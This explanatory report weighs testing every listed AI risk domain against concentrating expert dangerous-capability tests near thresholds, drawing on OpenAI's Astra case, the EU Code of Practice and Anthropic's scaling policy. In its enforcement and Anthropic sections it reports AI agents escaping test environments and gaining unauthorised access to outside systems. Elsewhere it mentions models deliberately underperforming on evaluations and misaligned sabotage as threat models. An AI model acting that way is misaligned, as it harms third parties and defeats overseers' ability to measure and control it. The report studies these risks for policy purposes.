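# Baseline coverage of every AI risk domain versus concentrating tests near capability thresholds

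## What is decided when a developer plans dangerous capability tests

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause severe harm, such as walking a novice through growing a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models run such tests before release and often during training, and some governments run their own. They need to, because nobody specifies in advance everything a general-purpose model will be able to do. Its developer trains it on a vast range of material and then has to find out. Nor can the developer easily strip out the danger and keep the benefit: the biological skill that speeds up drug discovery can also lower the barrier to making a weapon, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out.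 (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

A developer uses the test results to decide whether to release the model as it is, release it with extra safeguards, hold it back, or pause its training until security improves. Good testing takes time and specialists, and there is too little of both to examine every model thoroughly for every kind of harm. The developer therefore has to decide before testing which harms to look for and how hard to look.

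### The working vocabulary

A *risk domain* is a class of severe harm, such as cyber offence, that a developer or regulator lists for assessment. Within each domain, the developer sets one or more *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which it must add safeguards or change its release decision. For example, one biology threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is reached when a model gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

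The *margin* is the estimated distance between a model's ability in a domain and the next threshold. If novices working with a model still fail at most of the laboratory steps that an expert finds routine, the margin in biology is probably wide. Developers infer the margin from the previous model's results, general tests of reasoning and science, or a quick test in the domain itself, and any of these can mislead. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a model far from a threshold is still far from it even if the measurement is badly off, but near the threshold a small gain on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) may reflect real progress towards danger.

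Tests are broadly either light or deep. A *light test* is cheap, mostly automated and repeatable on every model. For example, a script might ask each new release several hundred virology questions and score the answers. The security company Gray Swan publicly tests new releases this way on its own benchmarks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models. A *deep test* is an expensive assessment by experts, such as a team of security researchers spending two weeks trying to get a model to attack a realistic network. Deep tests include laboratory studies, red-teaming (in which experts play the attacker) and *human uplift trials* (experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model).

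Examining a model closely takes much more effort than running automated comparisons. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum estimated that mostly automated comparisons take days, while closer expert examination of a model near a threshold takes up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings are worrying. It described realistic attack simulations, including uplift trials, as so demanding that running them on every model might not be feasible. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside experts often get little time with a model and restricted access to it. As a result, even the specialists who are available cannot always do their best work.

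Last, a *trigger* is a result or event, set in advance, that requires more testing. For example, a developer might decide that any model scoring above the average virologist on its question set goes to a panel of biologists for further testing. Triggers are easy to confuse with capability thresholds because both are often points on a scale, but crossing a capability threshold requires the developer to strengthen its protections or change how it releases the model.

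One case from 2026 shows these parts working together. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber offence. A model reaches that threshold, roughly, if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also told the US government that it would delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

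By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of writing working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this set than the company's previous model. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the threshold and released it two days later with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. A perfect score on a light test mostly shows that the test is too easy for the model. Experts had to test Astra on real, defended software to show what it could do beyond that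 point.

### Four separate choices

Cyber offence was on OpenAI's list of risk domains, and the company already believed its models were getting close to the capability threshold. Planning tests is harder for domains where nobody expects trouble. Arguments about those domains tend to treat four choices as one, though a developer can make each independently.

One decision is how many risk domains to list. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three, though the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI each have four, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses seven. These counts are only loosely comparable, since Google counts chemical, biological,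 radiological and nuclear weapons as one domain and another developer could count them as four. Companies keep their lists short on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum would reserve this kind of scrutiny for harms that are severe, have a credible pathway, could be sudden or irreversible, and that AI makes worse than existing tools already do. This filter is reasonable, but it depends on foresight, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

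A developer also decides how deeply to test each domain. Listing a domain doesn't settle this, since the minimum could be a hundred multiple-choice questions or a laboratory study lasting months. European rules already require developers of the most capable models to assess biological risk, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that the rules leave so much discretion over method that regulators struggle to compare one company's results with another's.

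A developer also decides how often to test. It can test at every saved stage of training, at every release, at fixed intervals, or only when a model has changed enough to matter. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to outside users, then runs lighter checks on later versions to see whether another full assessment is needed. An unchanged model may need retesting too, because people keep finding new prompting methods and tools that draw more ability out of released models. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

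The fourth choice, which gets the least attention, is who may waive the minimum. At Google, an internal governance body can let a low-risk release, for instance to a few trusted testers, go ahead without the full assessment. At OpenAI, under the 2025 framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. A minimum would be worth little if the manager of a late product launch could waive it. Skipping every domain that looks far from its threshold is also a standing waiver, and it gives considerable power to whoever estimates that distance.

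### Two things called coverage

Because these choices are independent, the word "coverage" can describe very different programmes. Suppose one developer lists three domains and has experts test each one, while another lists nine and runs a single automated benchmark in each. Both can truthfully claim to cover their whole list. But the first has good evidence about three kinds of harm and none about the other six, while the second has a little evidence about all nine, perhaps not enough on any of them to settle a hard release decision.

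Published measures of coverage differ just as much. In *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), coverage is the share of cells in a grid of risks that have an assigned test, a baseline for comparison and a threshold for escalation. A long list of lightly tested domains could score 100% on that measure. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) instead measures the share of benchmark questions that bear on each of the four risks in the European code. Harmful manipulation accounts for 88.2%, almost entirely because the count includes questions about bias and hallucination (making things up). Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together account for 1.7%, cyber offence for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. These figures show that the questions are unevenly distributed, but they are weak evidence of how well any given model has been tested, since a few hundred well-chosen tasks may be more useful than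 many thousands of loosely related ones. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a more even design, a nearly pure example of testing many domains lightly, which spreads 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks over the same four risks and caps how many items any one benchmark can contribute.

### One model, five domains

Supporters of *baseline coverage* hold that every listed domain should get a fixed minimum of testing each time, however large the margin seems. Supporters of *concentration* hold that expert testing should go only to models and domains where the margin looks small, because results elsewhere are unlikely to change a decision. The common compromise is to run a light test in every domain each time and bring in experts wherever a trigger requires them.

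In an invented example, a developer is preparing to release a model called Heron. The developer lists five risk domains: cyber offence, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (a model acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop). Heron's predecessor came close to the thresholds for cyber offence and biological weapons and fell well short of the other three. Heron is somewhat better at general reasoning, so the developer expects the same pattern with slightly smaller margins. The developer has an automated test for each domain. Before the planned release date, it also has enough expert time for either two deep tests or a brief session with a specialist in each of the five domains.

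| Domain | Estimated margin | Baseline coverage | Concentration | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Small | Light test and brief expert session | Deep test | Light test, then deep test |
| Biological weapons | Small | Light test and brief expert session | Deep test | Light test, then deep test |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Large | Light test and brief expert session | No new test | Light test; deep test only if triggered |
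| Harmful manipulation | Large | Light test and brief expert session | No new test | Light test; deep test only if triggered |
| Loss of control | Large | Light test and brief expert session | No new test | Light test; deep test only if triggered |

The baseline column depends on how much testing the developer requires as a minimum in each domain. If it required a deep test in all five, it would have to postpone the release or find more experts. If it required only the light test, it would be following the compromise without the triggers, and it would have no set plan for using the experts' time.

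Suppose the developer is wrong about how manipulative Heron is. Late in training, it tuned Heron to be a better sales assistant, which unintentionally made the model far more manipulative than its predecessor. Under concentration, nobody tests for this change. Under baseline coverage, the automated test and the specialist could each notice it. Under the compromise, the change is caught only if the light test picks it up strongly enough to set off the trigger.

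Or suppose the estimates were right and the danger is in biology, where Heron is slightly over the threshold in a way that shows only when novices work through a long laboratory task with its help. A brief session with a biologist could easily miss that. A deep test is much more likely to catch it, so concentration and the compromise both do well, and concentration costs less. If the danger is in a sixth domain that the developer never listed, all three policies miss it.

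Which of these stories is typical is partly a factual question, and the dispute rests on four arguments. *Surveillance value* is the benefit of knowing where a model stands in every listed domain, both to the developer and to outsiders who want evidence that somebody checked. *Surprise detection* is the chance of catching a dangerous ability where the developer expected none, as with Heron's salesmanship. Common surprises would weaken the case for concentrating tests, but if they almost never happen, much routine testing provides only reassurance. *Trend-tracking* is the use of repeated, comparable results to forecast when a margin will run out, which is hard to do for a domain the developer has skipped for three releases in a row. The fourth argument, *cost*, weighs against the other three. Testing takes money and time, but for a developer with very few biologists, the larger burden may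 be the hours they spend confirming that a danger is still remote.

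## The case for baseline coverage of every listed risk domain

A developer that skips a risk domain is relying on its own estimate of how far the model is from the capability threshold there. Supporters of baseline coverage think this is unwise, because the estimate goes out of date and the developer can't correct it without testing.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model with five risk domains, last tested for nuclear and radiological weapons two releases ago and found a wide margin. That result describes an older model. Since then the developer has trained its models further, let them run code and search the web, and given them longer to work on each answer. Any of these changes can raise a model's ability in a domain nobody had in mind. New prompting methods and tools can also shrink the margin without any change to the model.

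Concentrating tests near thresholds also tends to leave the more dangerous mistakes uncorrected. If the developer wrongly thinks Heron is close to the nuclear threshold, it sends in experts, who find that the danger is remote. The mistake wastes some of their time and then gets fixed. If the developer wrongly thinks Heron is far from the threshold, it sends nobody, so it gets no expert findings that could change its mind. The argument has limits, since general tests of science and reasoning give some indirect warning, and so do incidents after release. But waiting for an incident risks harm, and a developer can't tell how well general tests predict nuclear ability if it never measures nuclear ability.

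Baseline coverage is also easier for outsiders to verify. A regulator can check the rule "test all five domains before every release" by confirming that each domain has results dated before the release. To check the rule "test wherever the margin is small", the regulator has to work out whether the margin was small, and most of the evidence is inside the company. A fixed duty also makes companies easier to compare, because without one, a gap in a company's results could mean either that the model was safe or that nobody checked. Inspectors in other fields use fixed minimums for similar reasons.

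### The European Code, step by step

The EU has the fullest working version of this idea. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are, roughly, serious harms that come with very high capability and can spread widely. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns that duty into specific steps. The Code came out on July 10, 2025 and is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, and the rest have to show it some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers testing, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

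A signatory starts by identifying the risks its model could pose. Four are compulsory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** making attacks or accidents easier to cause, or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
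- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory can't drop one of these categories because its model looks weak there. Heron's developer would have to assess manipulation even if it believed the margin was wide. But how much a fixed list guarantees depends partly on how narrow its categories are, and these four are broad. Heron's separate domains for biological and nuclear weapons both fall under the first, and the Code doesn't prescribe a separate test for each kind of weapon. A developer could therefore study biology closely, do very little on nuclear weapons, and still argue that it had evaluated the listed risk.

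Signatories must also look beyond the four and draw up a wider list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then use past incidents and what they know about similar models to decide which of these risks their own model poses.

For every risk it has identified, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and gathers background evidence, for instance by interviewing experts. It also tests the model, works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The developer can choose test methods ranging from question sets to human uplift trials, but they must be state of the art.

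The testing must include an open-ended part, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what the model can do. A tester exploring freely might discover that Heron had become good at persuading technicians to share restricted drawings, which a fixed set of nuclear physics questions would not reveal.

Samwald and colleagues require much more than a light test. Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the domain, which a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field could demonstrate. They have to push the model at least as hard as a realistic attacker would and guard against it deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, including time to design the tests and fix bugs. That is about twice the Frontier Model Forum's estimate of a couple of weeks for a close expert look at a model near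 a threshold, although teams can work on several risks at once.

Developers must complete this full assessment before they put a model on the market. They must repeat it if something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the model acceptably safe, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better test method. Between full assessments, they run light tests at what the Code calls "trigger points", which they choose and justify in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training computation or an expansion to a wider group of users. A worrying result can require the developer to test more broadly or more deeply.

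The developer also sets measurable capability thresholds for each of the four risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. It compares its findings with these thresholds, leaves a margin for error, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The developer must also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, so that outsiders can check the work. The report must include all the relevant test results, an account of how the developer ran each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The samples are useful because a summary can make a badly run test look reassuring. A regulator who reads the samples may notice that the software kept crashing and that the low score had nothing to do with the model's ability.

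For each risk, the developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. If it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it may proceed without them but must account for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

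### The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models

Not every model needs all of this. If a company makes a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed, more outside testing may teach it little. The Code therefore lets the company treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have completed the full assessment, with its report already at the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

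The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After going through the risk identification step, the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date light benchmarks. The developer may disregard a small gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the two models, in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially. It also has no other good reason to think the risk has materially grown.

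The light benchmarks matter a lot because only the second of the three conditions requires a new measurement. The other two depend on what the developer happens to foresee or know.

| Duty | Ordinary model | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the four risks | Required | Required |
| Developer's own tests | Required | Required |
| Independent evaluation before release | Required unless no qualified evaluator can be found | Waived for that risk |
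| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Waived for that risk |
| Updated report every six months, for a company's most capable models | Required, with a few other exceptions | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Waived |

The developer must still justify the exception in its report to the AI Office, which can check the claim. But an exempt model can reach the market with no independent evaluation and no published summary, so everyone else has to trust the regulator. This weakens the argument for fixed duties on the grounds that outsiders can verify them.

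The exception also partly supports concentration, because outside experts are scarce and the Code allows an inexpensive test to help settle whether a developer needs them. But the support is limited, because concentration would exempt a model that is far from the next threshold, whereas the Code exempts one that is no more dangerous than a model already assessed. A model that has improved sharply therefore doesn't qualify even if it is still far from any threshold, while one just below a threshold can qualify if it is no more capable than its predecessor. In every case the developer needs a new result from the new model in that domain, so no listed domain goes completely unmeasured.

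Heron's developer might hope to use the exception for manipulation, with Heron's predecessor as the reference. If the light benchmark measures persuasion reasonably well, Heron's higher score rules out the exception. If it doesn't detect the change, the outcome depends on whether anyone at the company realises that tuning a model to sell things could also teach it to manipulate people. With a poor benchmark, the developer could therefore use the exception for the model that outside experts most needed to see.

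Small gains could also add up if each exempt model served as the reference for the next. The Code probably prevents this, though its wording could be read differently. A reference model released since the Code was published must have completed the full assessment, and under the Code an exempt model counts as having skipped parts of it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally. The European Commission still describes informal compliance talks as its preferred first tool, but it can now demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the Office's choices in its first months of enforcement would shape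 whether developers treated the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. Rules that took effect on August 10, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, cover how developers must provide access and how the Commission picks independent experts.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. On September 11, a Commission spokesman declared the AI Act "fully enforced" and mentioned recalling models as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, external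 evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The hardest cases so far are two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was investigating both companies by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Some lawyers argue that, because of its research exemption, the Act does not apply to what happens during testing. If they are right, the light tests that the Code requires during development may depend more on companies having signed the Code than on the law.

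Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 24 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how they had changed their risk assessments after the incidents. In an open letter, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

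The Commission is using its powers, but mostly to ask about incidents, security and monitoring. Its questions don't yet show that it can tell four thorough risk assessments from four thin ones. Judging the quality of the tests takes more staff and access than checking that a report has four chapters, and the Commission has few people for the job. The evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The open letter's signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power.

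### Who else wants a common minimum

Soon after the Code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter a "minimum standard of practice" and suggested that it might shape expectations worldwide. Governments outside the EU now want something similar. On September 22, 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts with enough access, and common standards across governments. Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports the call, does not list any risk domains. Without such a list, two countries could both require testing but test for quite different things.

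The American commitments are looser still. In September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, each company agreed to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, and to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

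The deadlines don't specify any risk domain or test, although that last phrase sounds like baseline coverage. Each company sets its own standards for safety controls, which need not include capability tests. One company could meet the deadlines by writing a minimum for cyber offence, and another by writing one for biological weapons. The deadlines also don't specify when the auditors must finish. An auditor could still check whether a company had followed its own standards, but not whether it had met the same minimum as its competitors.

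A shared American list could still emerge. The White House task force may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). California is also deciding how to implement its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and Ziosi expects the state's choices to matter across the United States and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). For now, the European Code is the clearest example of many developers agreeing to assess the same named risks.

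### Box-ticking, weak tests and missing dangers

Critics of fixed duties often say that companies will comply formally and learn nothing. Martino Lena (2026) makes a careful version of this argument in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The Code lets developers define what information is relevant, so a company can comply while disclosing little. Some of the most important choices also look like technical details. For example, when OpenAI tested its Astra model for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model could have done the task but declined.

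That choice is cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but such choices can make scores hard to compare. Suppose two models each complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuse 20 and fail 20. A developer that counts refusals as successes reports 80%, and one that counts them as failures reports 60%. Both developers have met the same duty, but a reader who compares the two scores will wrongly conclude that the models performed differently.

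Supporters of baseline coverage can accept all of this and still want a minimum. Martino Lena's own remedy is for the regulator to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgement calls, and for every developer to explain its choices. That would add to the fixed duties, and it would be hard to apply to a domain that a developer had skipped. Box-ticking is a good reason to make the requirements more specific, but a weaker reason to let each company decide which ones to meet, since that decision is also a judgement call and usually a less visible one.

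Weak tests are a more serious problem, because a pass can leave people more confident than they should be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Heron has crossed the nuclear threshold, and the developer's test catches half of such cases and never raises a false alarm. If Heron passes, the chance that it has crossed the threshold falls to about 2.6%. That is useful to know, but if managers read the pass as proof of safety and relax their precautions, they could end up worse off than if they had run no test and kept those precautions in place.

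One reply is that developers should report, along with the score, how much a test could have missed. The Code encourages this by requiring them to allow for error and make a serious effort to draw out what the model can do. A weak test can also reveal change even when it proves little about safety. If Heron's score in a neglected domain doubles between releases, somebody should find out why. Still, this reply works best for a demanding minimum like the Code's, which takes weeks of specialists' time. A developer that cuts its minimum to a short quiz saves that time, but the objection then applies in full.

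The last worry is that the real danger may not be on the list. A fixed list reflects what its drafters feared when they wrote it, and a company that works through it may think it has finished. To address this, the Code also requires signatories to search for other risks and test in an open-ended way. Those duties help, but they depend on the developer's imagination. The rules are also looser for risks outside the four listed, since a developer may use other criteria where measurable capability thresholds don't suit the risk.

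The list has held up fairly well so far. The open letter's signatories describe the 2026 attacks on outside systems as loss-of-control incidents, and the list had included both loss of control and cyber offence among its four risks a year earlier. Listing these risks did not prevent the attacks. Extra testing can also carry risks, since agents broke out during the tests meant to measure them.

Concentrating tests near known thresholds would also miss an unlisted danger, unless developers used the expert time they saved to search for new kinds of harm. They might, but the policy doesn't require it.

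## The case for concentrating expert testing near thresholds

Supporters of concentration judge a test by what the developer would do differently after seeing the result. If everyone working on Heron expects a nuclear specialist to find nothing, and the specialist finds nothing, the release goes ahead as planned and the company has used two weeks of scarce expertise to confirm what it already expected. A test's value is roughly the chance that its result changes a decision, multiplied by the harm that the change would prevent. That chance is substantial near a threshold and small far below or far above it. In the case far above, a developer that already treats a model as dangerous in biology gains little from another study showing that the model is good at biology.

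Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron has crossed the threshold in cyber offence, a 20% chance in biology, and a 1% chance in each of its other three domains. A deep test catches half of all crossings and a brief expert session catches a tenth. Over 100 releases like this one, the developer could expect:

- Two deep tests, in cyber offence and biology: 100 × (20% + 20%) × 50% = 20 crossings caught.
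- Five brief sessions, one in each domain: 100 × (20% + 20% + 1% + 1% + 1%) × 10% = about 4 crossings caught.

The gap comes from assuming that a brief session is a weak test. If a brief session caught a quarter of crossings, the five sessions would find about 11, still well short of 20. The assumption is fair for a danger like Heron's in biology, which only a long laboratory task reveals. The example treats every crossing as equally harmful and covers only experts' time. Automated questions take no biologist away from a deep test, so the argument gives little reason to leave them out.

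### How routine testing crowds out better testing

Anthropic ran into this problem in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company had promised to repeat its full set of tests every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the deadline led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy updates that the extra days let staff draw more ability out of the model, which improved the results. Some tests had omitted standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these, a capable model can look weak. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months.

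This is a company's own account of why it relaxed a rule, and it is about how often to test rather than how many domains to cover. But each extra domain takes hours from a limited pool of testers, so a long list of domains can leave too little time for careful work, just as a short deadline can.

### Anthropic's short list

The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It sets a threshold for each of four threat models, which are specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

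| Threat model | Threshold, roughly | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep or improve its current protections, such as filters on dangerous requests |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | The model replaces the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection |
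| Misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings | The model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them |
| Automated research | The model fully automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Finish ambitious security projects, log and analyse its own AI development, and publish reports for outside review |

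Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains in an appendix why the list is so short. The company expects that focusing on a few risks will produce sturdier safeguards and better analysis than spreading its attention thinly, and that some of the work will carry over to other risks. It picks threats mainly by expected damage, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and judges this sometimes with rough estimates and sometimes informally. It also requires that AI clearly add to the danger that other technologies already pose. Finally, it compares each scenario with history and ranks a type of attack lower if it has been rare or has done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.

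Anthropic also gives more weight to threats that come with little early warning. This partly answers the worry that a short list leaves everything else unwatched. If a harm builds up visibly, a company can track it through misuse reports and react in time, saving its advance testing for harms that could arrive all at once. Anthropic's threat intelligence researchers already track how people use its models in cyberattacks. But the events that serve as early warnings can themselves be harmful. In the summer of 2026, the warnings about cyber offence included AI models breaking into the systems of outside organisations.

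Anthropic narrows its testing further within automated research, and for now evaluates only AI research. Very fast progress in energy, robotics or weapons development could also upset the balance of power between countries. But the company thinks AI research probably suits current models best and is easier to assess than the other fields, and that faster AI research alone could quickly bring on all the other threats. The first and third are good reasons to start with AI research. Ease of assessment is a weaker one, because a field that is hard to measure can still be dangerous. A model might become very useful to missile designers before it could run an AI laboratory, and tests of AI research would give only indirect warning of that.

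The same threats make up Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). One of the eight claims in its argument about misalignment is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which any short list of threats has to assume. The list omits cyber offence, which the commentator Mowshowitz calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with them. Anthropic published the report a week after OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its "Critical" cyber threshold, so two leading companies were ranking the same danger very differently.

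Part of the difference may come from how bad a harm has to be before it counts. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It chose a high standard so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic's standard is higher still, and its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A very large cyberattack could therefore count as severe for OpenAI without meeting Anthropic's standard.

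This makes Anthropic's list an imperfect example of concentration. By August an Anthropic model had already broken into outside systems, so a wide margin could not justify keeping experts away from cyber offence. The severity of a harm is relevant to which domains a developer should list, while the decision-value argument is mostly about how to divide experts among the domains already listed. It does not support dropping a domain where models are already strong.

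### From capability growth to the calendar

Anthropic used to decide when to test a model by how much it had improved. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a preliminary check, followed by a full assessment if automated tests in risky domains indicated at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. Effective compute combines computing power with how efficiently the training methods use it, so tripling both increases it ninefold. A model below both limits needed no further testing, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order it.

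This approach concentrates expert testing in time, starting it only when a model has changed enough to make the old results unreliable. Anthropic set the six-month limit as a stopgap because it had no way to measure how much fine-tuning adds to a model's abilities.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold rule. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. It must address at least the four threats in the table. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

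Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite go well beyond testing. It argues that one careful company can't keep the world safe while its rivals press ahead, so it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also concluded that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore thinks developers should have to make a strong argument for safety, and that a fixed list of safeguards would be too rigid. It chose the slower schedule because it wants its Risk Reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each new model.

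A rule based on growth also needs a test that can still measure growth, because once a test has reached its ceiling, a fourfold improvement can produce the same score as no improvement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of one unreleased model because the company's most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in ability.

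In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the schedule's interval of three to six months is long when new models appear every two months. The separate analyses address much of this objection, as Mowshowitz acknowledged, but Anthropic itself judges whether a new model is "significantly" more capable.

Even this policy requires, at a minimum, a written analysis of four threats twice a year. Anyone can check from the publication dates and chapter headings whether Anthropic has met this requirement, as supporters of baseline coverage want. But Anthropic may group similar models and choose its own evidence, so a chapter on new biological weapons doesn't guarantee that a biologist has recently tested every model it covers.

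### What OpenAI wants outside experts to examine

OpenAI has also long tended to favor depth. In an early beta version of its framework, it intended to "go deep" in the domains it tracked to test for worst cases, while watching more broadly for unforeseen dangers. On September 22, 2026, it took a similar approach to outside testing by naming four areas for independent safety assessors to work on, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

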